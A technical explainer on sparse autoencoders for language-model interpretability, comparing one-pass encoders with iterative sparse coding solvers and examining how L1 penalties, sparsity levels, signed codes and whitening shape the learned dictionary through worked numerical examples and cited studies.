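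If the encoder's rows are the atoms, a threshold shared by all latents can't turn off the menu latent without also turning off the Korean and recipe latents. A TopK encoder with k = 2 keeps the menu latent and drops either the Korean or the recipe latent.

Training can do better, because most SAEs learn their encoder weights separately from the atoms. If legal text never occurs in the data, only three atoms matter, and one matrix can recover their coefficients exactly. The menu latent is then 1.89 times the third coordinate, which is zero for a Korean recipe. But this encoder is badly wrong for combinations missing from its training data. If legal text does appear, the menu latent wrongly activates at 1.89.

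Other weights don't solve this for a latent that fires above a fixed threshold. The menu atom is a mixture of the three pairs that don't contain it:

a₃ = 0.34(a₁ + a₂) + 0.26(a₁ + a₄) + 0.26(a₂ + a₄)

The weights add up to less than 1, and the threshold can't be negative, because otherwise the latent would fire on an empty signal. So a latent that detects menus must also fire falsely for at least one of the three pairs.

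TopK is less constrained, because it compares latents with one another. If the menu latent has weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and the other three latents use their own atoms as weights, TopK picks the right two atoms for all six pairs when both atoms are equally strong. It still picks a wrong atom when Korean is less than two-thirds as strong as recipes, and some of its coefficients are wrong even when it picks the right atoms.

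### Choosing atoms one at a time

Orthogonal matching pursuit builds a code by repeating three steps:

1. Compare every atom with the residual, which is the part of the signal not yet explained, and add the atom with the largest absolute inner product.
2. Recompute the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far, so that together they fit the signal as closely as possible.
3. Subtract this fit from the signal to get the new residual.

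For the Korean recipe, it first picks the menu atom with a coefficient of 1.2, which leaves a residual of (0.28, 0.28, −0.635). Legal text now fits best, with an inner product of −0.635. Recomputing both coefficients gives 1.67a₃ − 0.88a₄, which equals the signal exactly, so the algorithm stops even though both atoms are wrong. Ordinary matching pursuit, which doesn't recompute the coefficients, approaches the same code by alternating between a₃ and a₄.

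L1 minimisation returns a₁ + a₂, whose L1 norm is 2, compared with 2.55 for this code. Forbidding negative coefficients would also have been enough here, since a₁ + a₂ is the only exact code without them.

### Adjusting all the coefficients together

The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimises ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ for one signal at a time. It starts from z = 0 and repeats

z ← soft(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz), ηλ)

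It compares the residual with every atom, moves each coefficient by η times the result, and then pulls each coefficient towards zero by ηλ. Coefficients that would cross zero stop at zero. The step size η has to be small enough for the dictionary, and 0.5 works here.

With λ = 0.1 and non-negative coefficients, the first iteration gives 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0, so the menu coefficient is still the largest. But the three atoms together overshoot in the third coordinate, and only reducing the menu coefficient can correct that. By the third iteration, the Korean and recipe coefficients are larger than the menu coefficient. After about 50 iterations, the code has nearly settled at 0.86, 0.86, 0.07 and 0. The small remaining menu coefficient is due to the penalty and disappears as λ approaches zero.

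FISTA, the fast version of ISTA, extrapolates from the last two codes before each step. This gives the iterations momentum, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that with it, the error after t iterations falls in proportion to 1/t².

| Method | Korean | Recipes | Menus | Legal text | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with atoms as rows, threshold 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.97 |
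| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | −0.88 | 0 |
| ISTA or FISTA, λ = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.02 |
| L1 minimisation among exact codes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 2008 Christopher Rozell, Don Johnson, Richard Baraniuk and Bruno Olshausen showed how a neural circuit could do this computation. In their locally competitive algorithm, each atom has a unit with an internal state u, comparable to the voltage of a nerve cell. The unit produces an output z only when u exceeds the threshold λ, and z is then the amount by which it does. The states change at the rate

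Dᵀx − u − (DᵀD − I)z

The first term is the input from the signal, and the second is a leak that pulls the state back to zero. The third is inhibition from the other active units, in proportion to how much their atoms overlap with this unit's atom. Units with orthogonal atoms don't inhibit each other, so the competition is local.

In the example, the menu unit receives 1.2 from the signal. Once the circuit settles, the Korean and recipe units each subtract 0.6 × 0.86, which leaves 0.17. That is 0.07 above the threshold, the same answer as ISTA. Zhu and Rozell used this kind of network to reproduce end-stopping and other effects in the visual cortex.

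### One step, or a few learned ones

An SAE encoder is closely related to these solvers. In *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, Denil (2013) considers an encoder that takes the inner product of the signal x with each atom of the dictionary D, subtracts λ and sets negative values to zero. He proves that this is the first step of ISTA on the non-negative sparse coding problem, starting from zero with a step size of 1. Because the code z starts at zero, the residual is the signal itself, and the update reduces to max(0, Dᵀx − λ).

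An SAE whose encoder matrix is the transpose of its dictionary therefore runs only one iteration of a sparse coding solver, after which the menu atom still has the largest coefficient. The encoder never compares a residual with the atoms, so explaining away never starts.

Denil wanted to explain why such simple encoders had done so well at image classification in 2011. He ran several solvers for different numbers of iterations and trained a classifier on the resulting codes. Two of the solvers, including FISTA, gave lower accuracy after many iterations than after one. He had tuned the settings for one iteration, so this doesn't show that better codes are worse for classification. He also found the quality of the codes and the accuracy of the classifier "surprisingly uncorrelated", which is a reason not to judge an encoder by classification alone.

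Gregor and LeCun proposed a compromise in 2010, called LISTA (learned ISTA). ISTA can be written as a network in which every layer computes

z_new = soft(Vz + Wx, θ)

with V = I − ηDᵀD, W = ηDᵀ and θ = ηλ. LISTA keeps this form but stops after a fixed number of layers, and it learns V, W and θ from examples for which a slow solver has already found the codes. The matrix V lets the latents inhibit one another, as in the locally competitive algorithm. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that 10 to 20 learned layers can match the quality of more than 100 FISTA iterations. The multistep encoder of Nelson and colleagues has the same structure, with AbsTopK in place of soft thresholding.

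LISTA still amortises inference, since its weights are fixed after training. Unlike an SAE, it is trained to match the right codes for its dictionary, which are computed in advance. An SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together, and the reconstruction error does not require the encoder to return the code a solver would choose.

### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the code an encoder returns and the best sparse code for the same signal.

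O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder made of one matrix and a ReLU must have such a gap. They assume more atoms than dimensions, signals with up to k active atoms where k is at least 2, and a dictionary with the restricted isometry property, so that a good solver could recover every code. The argument goes like this:

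- Give the encoder a signal that contains only atom i. Latent i must return the right coefficient, and every other latent must be zero or negative before the ReLU.
- Now add atom j. The values before the ReLU simply add up, and latent i must still return the same coefficient, so atom j must contribute exactly zero to it.
- This holds for every pair. The table of responses of m latents to m atoms is therefore zero everywhere except on the diagonal, which gives it rank m.
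- But the signal has only d dimensions, so the table can't have a rank above d, and d is smaller than m.

In the four-atom example, the menu latent would have to be completely unaffected by Korean, recipes and legal text. Its encoder vector would therefore have to be at right angles to all three atoms, and only the zero vector is.

The theorem implies that the gap isn't zero, but it doesn't give the gap's size. Its standard is a perfect code for every possible combination of atoms. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't contradict older results, which show that a one-pass encoder close to the true dictionary can recover typical random codes with high probability. A single layer could in principle be nearly perfect on the combinations that occur in real text, so the size of the gap has to be measured experimentally. The theorem also doesn't apply to encoders with several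 layers.

Their main experiments use artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They score a method by the correlation between each true feature and its best-matching latent, averaged over features, so 1 is perfect. This lets them test the encoder and the dictionary separately:

- With the true codes available as training targets, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder.
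- With the true dictionary fixed, encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE. Optimising the code of each signal, starting from the SAE's own answer, scored highest.
- With neither available, which is the usual situation, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods. Optimising the codes with the SAE's dictionary gave about the same score as the SAE's encoder.

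In the last two results, better inference helped when the dictionary was correct, but made almost no difference with a dictionary the SAE had learned.

Eight dimensions is very small. The first experiment, where the true codes are available for training, gave a slightly larger gap with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. It is the only experiment with a published large-scale test.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three encoders on GPT-2 small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 atoms. One was a standard SAE, one had a hidden layer, and the third ran 100 steps of a locally competitive algorithm for every batch. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they scored latents by how well a language model's descriptions predicted their activations. The median score over 500 latents was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and around 0.6 for each of the other two.

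So a stronger encoder doesn't necessarily produce latents that are harder to understand, which had been one worry about giving up the simple design. But the method closest to proper sparse inference showed no gain. It also had the highest reconstruction error of the three, and O'Neill and colleagues suspect they hadn't trained it well.

### Matching pursuit inside an SAE

Another option is to make the encoder iterative. *From Flat to Hierarchical* introduces the MP-SAE, whose encoder runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps. Gradient descent trains the dictionary through all the steps. The MP-SAE has no separate encoder matrix, so it has about half the parameters of a standard SAE with the same dictionary size.

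Later atoms only have to explain what earlier ones left over, so the atoms in a dictionary can overlap more. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared the MP-SAE with four one-pass designs on images of handwritten digits. The MP-SAE's dictionary had the most overlap, but the atoms it chose for any one image overlapped less than those the other SAEs chose. They argue that one-pass encoders implicitly favour dictionaries whose atoms are nearly at right angles, because one-step recovery has guarantees only for such dictionaries.

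On four vision models, the MP-SAE also reconstructed activations better than standard SAEs at the same sparsity. Its users can change the number of steps after training, and an extra step never increases the error, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse when k differs from its training value.

A more direct test used artificial data with 20 known features arranged in a tree. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. Only the MP-SAE reproduced the overlaps both between siblings and across levels, and it did so only when siblings overlapped little or moderately.

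Greedy selection also has faults, as the Korean recipe shows. The MP-SAE first picks the menu atom, with a coefficient of 1.2, then the Korean and recipe atoms, with 0.28 each. The remainder is a negative amount of legal text. The encoder selects atoms by the largest inner product, not the largest absolute value, so it can't remove this remainder, and the squared error stays at 0.40. The incorrect menu atom also stays in the code, with a coefficient more than four times that of either correct atom.

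Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the general problem that when a signal contains two overlapping atoms, the first one chosen is also credited with part of the second's contribution. Matching pursuit never corrects this, whereas FISTA and LISTA can lower a coefficient or set it back to zero. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents the MP-SAE as a way to study hierarchical features and does not claim that it is a better design in general.

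Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame the shared encoder for many familiar SAE problems, including latents that never fire, latents that fire too often, and features that split across latents or absorb one another. All these problems became clearly milder when the researchers refined the encoder's codes for each input or did without the encoder. They also propose a compromise that takes less computation, which groups latents by how much the directions associated with each one vary.

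Their intervention is good evidence that the encoder contributes to these problems, but the encoder can't be the only cause. Dorrell showed that an optimal dictionary has no latent that fires only when one particular other latent does. This result concerns the training objective, so it would hold even with a perfect solver.

### New combinations of familiar features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to separate the encoder from the dictionary. They were interested in combinations of features that never occur in the training data, because a fixed encoder may rely on which features usually appear together, while a solver that starts afresh for each signal does not.

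In the smallest example, three features share two dimensions and two are active at a time. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. This is like training a model on Korean recipes and news about recipes, but no Korean news. The test data contain only the missing pair. In the larger experiments, feature 1 occurs only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in testing. A simple classifier then predicts from the code whether feature 1 is above 0.5.

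The first test, called the oracle, ran FISTA with the true dictionary. On the new combinations, a classifier using the resulting codes was right about 97% of the time at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. The activations therefore contain enough information, and any failure must come from the dictionary or the encoder. A classifier using SAE codes did not consistently do better than one using the raw activations.

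Adding capacity to the encoder didn't help with the new combination. In the three-feature example, an extra layer with 256 units let the SAE recover familiar combinations almost perfectly, but it assigned every signal from the new combination to a pair from the training data. The encoder trained without legal text failed in the same way.

More data didn't help the SAEs much either. Using 100 features in 47 dimensions, the team compared them with classical dictionary learning, which alternates between running FISTA and updating the atoms. On the correlation score that O'Neill and colleagues used, the classical method rose from about 0.5 with 100 training signals to 0.98 with 1,000. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, and JumpReLU fell below 0.1.

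Barin-Pacela and colleagues then froze the dictionary of each trained SAE and computed new codes with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the SAE's own code. This should have raised the score substantially if the encoder were the main problem. The score mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, whichever method produced the codes, while classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 where it worked. The SAEs' atoms had the right length but pointed in the wrong directions. Trying a wide range of penalties for FISTA brought only modest improvements. They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

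### Poor encoder or poor dictionary?

Their own results include an important exception, an SAE whose bottleneck was the encoder. With 100 features, the TopK SAE learned a good dictionary, whose atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. FISTA scored 0.87 on new combinations using that dictionary. But only about half of the latents the TopK encoder switched on were correct, and its codes had levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even on familiar combinations.

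That fits what O'Neill and colleagues found with a known dictionary. A solver can't find the right code if the atoms are wrong, but once they are roughly right, it finds a much better code than a one-pass encoder does. So whether a solver would help language-model SAEs depends on how close their atoms are to the right ones.

In the large experiments, the dictionary seems to be at fault. With 5,000 features, the SAEs' atoms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. Even TopK, which switched on the correct number of latents, chose the right ones just 3% of the time. Results on other artificial data support the same diagnosis, since the SAEs that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested recovered 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance.

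But Barin-Pacela and colleagues used only 5,000 training signals in the experiments that varied the number of features. With 10 features active at a time, each feature appears in about 10 signals if there are 5,000 features, and in about five if there are 10,000. Classical dictionary learning also failed at that size, with a similarity of about 0.25. The theorems on dictionary learning require at least m log m signals for m atoms, which is about 43,000 signals for 5,000 atoms. The experiment that varied the amount of data covered only 100 features. These results are therefore weak evidence about SAEs trained on billions of activations, where a lack of data is much less likely to be the problem.

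The swap also has a limitation that more data wouldn't remove, because it replaces the encoder only after the dictionary has adapted to it. During training, an atom changes according to the signals for which its latent fires. If the menu latent fires for Korean recipes, gradient descent will pull the menu atom towards them. So a poor encoder can produce a poor dictionary, and replacing the encoder afterwards won't fix it. The comparison at 100 features is consistent with this, since the classical method used a proper solver throughout and learned better atoms than the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the problem to amortising dictionary learning. But TopK learned good atoms with a one-pass encoder, so such an encoder doesn't always spoil the dictionary.

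Results on real activations are inconclusive. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text datasets on layer-12 activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. They compared the raw activations with TopK SAE codes and FISTA codes, using 16,384 atoms in each dictionary.

| Input to the classifier | Mean accuracy over eight datasets |
|---|---|
| FISTA codes, with their own learned dictionary | 95.79% |
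| Raw activations | 95.62% |
| TopK SAE codes | 94.63% |

FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. Its lead over the SAE was 1.16 points, but FISTA had its own dictionary in this test, so the lead could come from better atoms, better inference or both. Its lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 points. The test also contained no new combinations of features, because no public benchmark holds them out for natural text. And Denil's experiments suggest that a classifier can do well with codes that are far from the sparse coding solution.

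In the same test on Pythia-70M, the scores were even closer, at 92.38% for FISTA and 92.21% for each of the other two. The dictionaries in this test were learned from only 50,000 tokens, so it didn't test SAEs at their best.

### The cost of more steps

An encoder pass multiplies the activation by one matrix. A FISTA iteration uses the dictionary twice, once to compute Dz and once to compare the residual with the atoms. The 200 iterations that Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran for each Gemma activation therefore took roughly as much compute as 400 encoder passes. LISTA needs far fewer steps, but its matrix V has a weight for every pair of latents. With 16,384 latents, that is 268 million weights per layer, compared with 38 million in an ordinary encoder for Gemma-2-2B. Each step of matching pursuit takes little compute, but the steps must run in sequence, which makes poor use of graphics processors.

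The extra computation matters for training. In the artificial experiments, classical dictionary learning took about as long as SAEs up to about 1,000 latents, but its run time grew to as much as 6,000 seconds at the largest sizes. By comparison, the largest SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents.

They hardly matter for analysis, because a researcher who wants to know whether Korean is active in a particular sentence needs codes for only a few dozen tokens and can run 200 iterations for each. Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest a practical compromise that uses a standard SAE or LISTA to learn the dictionary and FISTA to compute the codes that people interpret. If the Korean latent is active in the SAE but inactive in the FISTA code at a similar sparsity level and reconstruction error, other atoms probably caused the encoder to activate it incorrectly.

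## What do the penalty, the sparsity level and the data preparation decide?

The L1 penalty put the last 0.07 of the menu atom in the code for a Korean recipe, so running FISTA for longer would not have removed it. Even a perfect solver only finds the best code for a given penalty. Someone has to choose that penalty, the number of active atoms and how to scale the data, and these choices affect which atoms a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns.

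### How much L1 takes off

Take a single atom of length 1, and let x be the coefficient that would fit the signal exactly. With an L1 penalty, the best coefficient c minimises

½(x − c)² + λ|c|

For positive c, the slope of this expression is c − x + λ, which is zero at c = x − λ. If x is below λ, the slope is positive for every c above zero, so the best choice is c = 0. With λ = 0.2, a coefficient of 1 becomes 0.8, and a coefficient of 0.15 becomes 0.

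Statisticians call this shrinkage. O'Neill and colleagues trace it to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1 penalties, and credit Wright and Sharkey with identifying it in SAEs in 2024, under the name "feature suppression". If the atoms are at right angles, every active coefficient loses the same amount, so weak features lose a larger share of their value. At λ = 0.2, a coefficient of 3 loses 7% and one of 0.3 loses 67%.

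*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives Wright and Sharkey's formula for SAEs, in which a true activation g shrinks to g − λd/2. The number of dimensions d appears because many SAE losses average the squared error over the dimensions but sum the penalty over the latents. In a layer with 512 dimensions, a λ of 0.001 reduces every active latent by 0.256. Values of λ from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

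Shrinkage is easy to measure because it makes the reconstructions too short. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that shrinkage grew with λ in standard SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested for it more directly by keeping the latents that each SAE had selected and recomputing only their values. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the values by nearly a quarter on average. For a TopK SAE, the error also fell somewhat, but the average value didn't change.

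### Old cures under new names

Statistics and signal processing had several methods for correcting shrinkage. The simplest is refitting, which uses L1 only to select the atoms and then recomputes their coefficients without a penalty. In the one-atom example, this restores the coefficient from 0.8 to 1.

Reweighted L1, which Candès, Wakin and Boyd proposed in 2008, solves the problem several times. After each pass, it resets the penalty on each coefficient to λ divided by the sum of that coefficient's latest magnitude and a small constant. With λ = 0.2 and a constant of 0.1, a coefficient of 3 shrinks to 2.8 in the first pass. Its penalty then falls to 0.2/2.9, or about 0.07, so the second pass gives 2.93. A coefficient of 0.3 first shrinks to 0.1, which raises its penalty to 1, and the second pass sets it to zero.

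Hard thresholding replaces the L1 norm with a count of the non-zero coefficients. Keeping a coefficient adds λ to the penalty, whatever its size, while dropping it adds ½x² to the error. The total is therefore smallest when a coefficient keeps its full value if x is above √(2λ), which is 0.63 for λ = 0.2, and is set to zero otherwise.

The newer SAE designs correspond closely to these remedies. Gated SAEs, like refitting, separate the choice of latents from the estimate of their values. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits* describes another version of refitting, which freezes the encoder after training and then adjusts the decoder and a scale factor for each latent using only the reconstruction error. However, a scale factor can't fully undo a subtraction. If a latent's values of 1 and 0.4 have each been reduced by 0.2, restoring the first takes a factor of 1.25 and restoring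 the second takes a factor of 2.

JumpReLU and TopK are both forms of hard thresholding. Denil derived the earlier ReLU encoder from the first step of ISTA, and *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) described a ReLU with a bias as a shrinkage function for positive values. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives JumpReLU and TopK from the same kind of step by changing the penalty. Penalizing the number of non-zero coefficients gives JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ), and limiting that number to k gives TopK.

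TopK has a longer history as well. Iterative hard thresholding, a compressed sensing method from around 2008, repeats

z ← keep the k largest of z + Dᵀ(x − Dz)

where "largest" refers to absolute value. A TopK encoder performs the first of these steps with learned weights and non-negative values. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had used the same idea in their k-sparse autoencoder of 2013, which they trained on images. Its encoder was the transpose of its decoder, whereas most TopK SAEs learn the two separately.

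Reweighted L1 has no close counterpart among the common SAE designs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) mentions two attempts to reduce shrinkage with other penalties, which had mixed success.

Removing the penalty on large coefficients also has a drawback, because the objective no longer discourages large coefficients whose contributions partly cancel. In many language models, a few huge values put nearly all the variance of the activations along one direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0) and the signal is (12, 0). One atom along (1, 0) with a coefficient of 12 reconstructs the signal exactly. So do the atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with coefficients of 10 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK does not distinguish between the two codes if k is at least 2, whereas an L1 penalty favours the single atom, whose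 code has an L1 norm of 12 rather than 20.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different random seeds and picked out the 50 latents in each whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. On average, only 6.4% of these latents had a counterpart in another run. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised this to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside the activations' dominant direction changed by less than 1%. Combining TopK with an L1 penalty may therefore work better than choosing between them, at least for activations dominated by one direction.

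### When L1 selects the wrong atom

Shrinkage can also add atoms that don't belong in the code. The Korean recipe was a₁ + a₂, and the menu atom has an inner product of 0.6 with each of those atoms. The L1 penalty shrinks both correct coefficients by λ, which leaves a residual of λ(a₁ + a₂). The menu atom's inner product with this residual is 1.2λ, and an atom enters the code when that product exceeds λ, so the menu atom enters. Solving for all three coefficients together gives the menu atom a coefficient of about 0.71λ, which is the 0.07 that ISTA returned at λ = 0.1.

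In 2006 Peng Zhao and Bin Yu gave a general condition for when this happens. For non-negative codes, let D_S contain the atoms that belong in the code, and let **1** be a list of ones. L1 can reliably select the right atoms only if every other atom a satisfies

aᵀD_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹**1** ≤ 1

They called this the irrepresentable condition. When the correct atoms are at right angles to each other, the left side is the sum of a's inner products with them, which is 1.2 for the menu atom.

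Zhao and Yu studied regression, where researchers can keep collecting measurements, and showed that when the condition fails, more measurements don't solve the problem for any λ. A smaller λ shrinks the wrong coefficient but doesn't make it zero. Setting λ to zero works only for exact signals, since otherwise the code uses extra atoms to fit the noise.

Random dictionaries rarely break the condition at SAE sizes. With 40 active atoms in 768 dimensions, the left side has a standard deviation of about 0.23 for an inactive atom, so only a few signals in a hundred would have an inactive atom above 1. Groups of related features are more likely to break the condition, because two active atoms are enough if a third overlaps strongly with both. Reweighted L1 can help in such cases. For the Korean recipe, its second pass raises the penalty on the menu atom to about 0.6 and removes that atom.

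### Where λ and k come from

Signal-processing researchers often know roughly how noisy their recordings are, and they can use this to set λ. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, its largest inner product with m atoms of length 1 is typically around σ√(2 ln m), or 4.1σ for 4,096 atoms. Chen, Donoho and Saunders recommended this value for λ because it is just high enough to keep most noise out of the code. A greedy method like matching pursuit can instead stop when the residual's length falls to about σ√d, the typical length of the noise.

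Researchers who don't know the noise level can hide part of the data, such as some of an image's pixels, and choose the penalty or sparsity level that predicts the hidden part best. This tends to keep too many atoms, because small wrong coefficients do little harm to predictions. They can instead choose the setting that gives the shortest total description of the dictionary, the codes and the remaining errors.

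None of these methods carries over easily to SAEs. Nobody knows which part of an activation is noise. Delisle and Tan cite work by Engels and colleagues showing that much of the SAE error is linearly predictable from the activation, which would not be true of random noise. Held-out error helps little because SAEs train on billions of examples and barely overfit, so error on new activations keeps falling as k grows. The description-length method for SAEs compares only dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction error, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) point out in *Sparse but Wrong*, so it can't select a sparsity level for a dictionary of a given size.

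SAE researchers therefore usually train at several values of k or λ and plot the reconstruction error against L0. They choose the dictionary size in much the same way. Bricken and colleagues kept finding more features, and rarer ones, as they enlarged their dictionaries. They doubted that the "correct number of features" is always well defined, since a larger dictionary may show the same structure at a finer resolution. They estimated that an SAE with 100 latents for each of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, so researchers may have to choose a size based on their compute budget rather than on theory.

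### What a wrong L0 does to the atoms

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that, contrary to what these plots suggest, not every sufficiently low L0 is a reasonable choice, and a lower error at a given L0 does not always mean a better SAE.

Suppose, for example, that the Korean feature K and the recipe feature r have atoms of length 1 at right angles. Most tokens contain neither feature, and the rest are split equally between K alone, r alone and K + r. An SAE with k = 2 can reconstruct all of these tokens perfectly with the atoms K and r. With k = 1, the same atoms leave a squared error of 1 on K + r. Replacing r with the atom 0.53K + 0.85r lowers that error to 0.11 but adds an error of 0.28 on r alone, so the total falls from 1 to 0.38. The wrong dictionary has the lower loss, so training will favour a recipe latent that is partly about Korean.

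Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw the same effect in artificial data with five features, two of them active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, it mixed some of the first feature into the atoms for the other four, even though training had started from the correct dictionary. When the first feature tended to be absent when the others were present, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of it instead.

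In a larger test, with 50 features and 11 active on average, they compared the trained SAE with one built from the true atoms. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88, so a researcher who went by the usual plot would have rejected the correct SAE. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error.

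An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but in these tests it left many latents correct, whereas one that was too low damaged all of them. The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong atoms. Makhzani and Frey had also started with a large k and lowered it gradually, but they did so to keep units from falling out of use.

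To find a suitable L0 for real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that could use only a few latents were also most accurate near that point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse, since many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

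The evidence from artificial data is strong, but the figure of 200 is much less certain. Their measure treats overlap between atoms as a sign of mixing, but the directions of related features may themselves overlap. The measure was also nearly flat over a wide range of L0 on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They suspect that an L0 of 750 on another layer was too high for some latents and too low for others, in which case no single value is right.

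An L0 of 200 would also make the codes harder to recover. By Donoho and Tanner's formula, L1 minimisation with a random dictionary of this size could recover most codes with up to roughly 430 active atoms, but could recover all codes only if they had at most about 160.

### Can a coefficient be negative?

Olshausen and Field allowed coefficients of either sign, as most classical methods do. Standard SAEs don't, so they need two latents to represent a pair of opposites such as male and female. Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits one concept in half, and they designed AbsTopK to avoid it. In one example, a single AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

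In tests on four language models, AbsTopK generally had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU and scored better on probing and steering tasks. One steering test used each SAE to make Qwen3-4B refuse harmful requests. At layer 18, AbsTopK scored 81.3 on the safety benchmark and 75.9 on a test of general knowledge, while TopK scored 78.2 and 75.2. A simple method that used labelled examples scored 80.6 and 75.8, so these differences are small.

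Nelson and colleagues argue that when codes can't be negative, trained dictionaries often contain both an atom and its near-opposite. Such a pair pushes the mutual coherence close to its maximum of 1, but the classical recovery guarantees apply only when coherence is low.

Whether signed codes make sense depends on the features. Gender may have two opposite poles, but Korean is either present or absent, so a negative amount of Korean has no clear meaning. Opposite atoms can also represent unrelated concepts. In one of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the network stored four unrelated features as two pairs of opposite directions. AbsTopK could represent each pair with one latent, which would reconstruct the activations well but make each latent polysemantic.

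Signed codes, which allow negative coefficients, also lose some protection against ambiguity, because a Korean recipe could be represented as a restaurant menu minus some legal text.

### Whitening

Squared error gives the most weight to the directions in which the data vary most. If the signal has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a 10% error in the first adds as much squared error as ignoring the second completely. Olshausen and Field filtered their photographs for this reason. Full whitening goes further by subtracting the mean, rotating the data onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation.

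SAE researchers mostly left out whitening. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2025) tested it on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The accuracy of classifiers that used a single latent rose from 0.757 to 0.812 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.754 to 0.809 for TopK SAEs, while the share of variance explained fell by about four points in both.

Whitening significantly improved only the ReLU SAEs on two tests of whether switching off latents removes one concept without disturbing others. One of their scores rose by 372%, from 0.021 to 0.098, but was still below the 0.141 that TopK scored without whitening.

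It isn't clear why whitening helped. Sarawatula and Klindt undid the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so the high-variance directions kept their extra weight in the loss. The gains may come from easier optimisation, as their two-dimensional simulation suggests, or from applying the penalty to rescaled coefficients.

Delisle and Tan tested data preparation in models where one direction dominates. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their standard SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. They removed this direction before training, added it back afterwards, and compared the result with whitening and with normalising each activation separately. The table comes from a separate set of runs and shows the share of variance outside the dominant direction that each SAE failed to explain.

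| Preparation | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 32.3% | 19.8% |
| Dominant direction removed | 13.4% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Each activation normalised | 13.8% | 47.4% | 19.5% |

Data preparation made a large difference only for Qwen, where the dominant direction held more than 99% of the variance. Normalising each activation made matters worse there. Checking how a layer's variance is distributed before choosing a preparation would be more sensible than using the same one for every model.

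Researchers also have to fix the scale of the atoms. Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of each atom during training so that all coefficients had about the same variance. SAEs with an L1 penalty usually give every atom length 1, which *Saturating Auto-Encoders* had suggested for L1 penalties in 2013. Equalizing the variances penalizes rare features more than fixing the length does, because a rare feature then needs very large coefficients when it does occur.

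### Atoms that never fire

Some atoms drop out of use during training. K-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2006, replaces a rarely used atom with the signal that the current dictionary represents worst, scaled to length 1.

In an SAE, unused latents are harder to recover, because a latent that never fires receives no gradient. Bricken and colleagues resampled such latents at four points in training. They replaced the atom of each latent that had not fired for 12,500 steps with an input scaled to length 1, choosing inputs with probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss on them. They pointed the latent's encoder weights at the same input but made them a fifth of the average length, so that the latent would fire weakly at first. Apart from the encoder, this is nearly the K-SVD rule.

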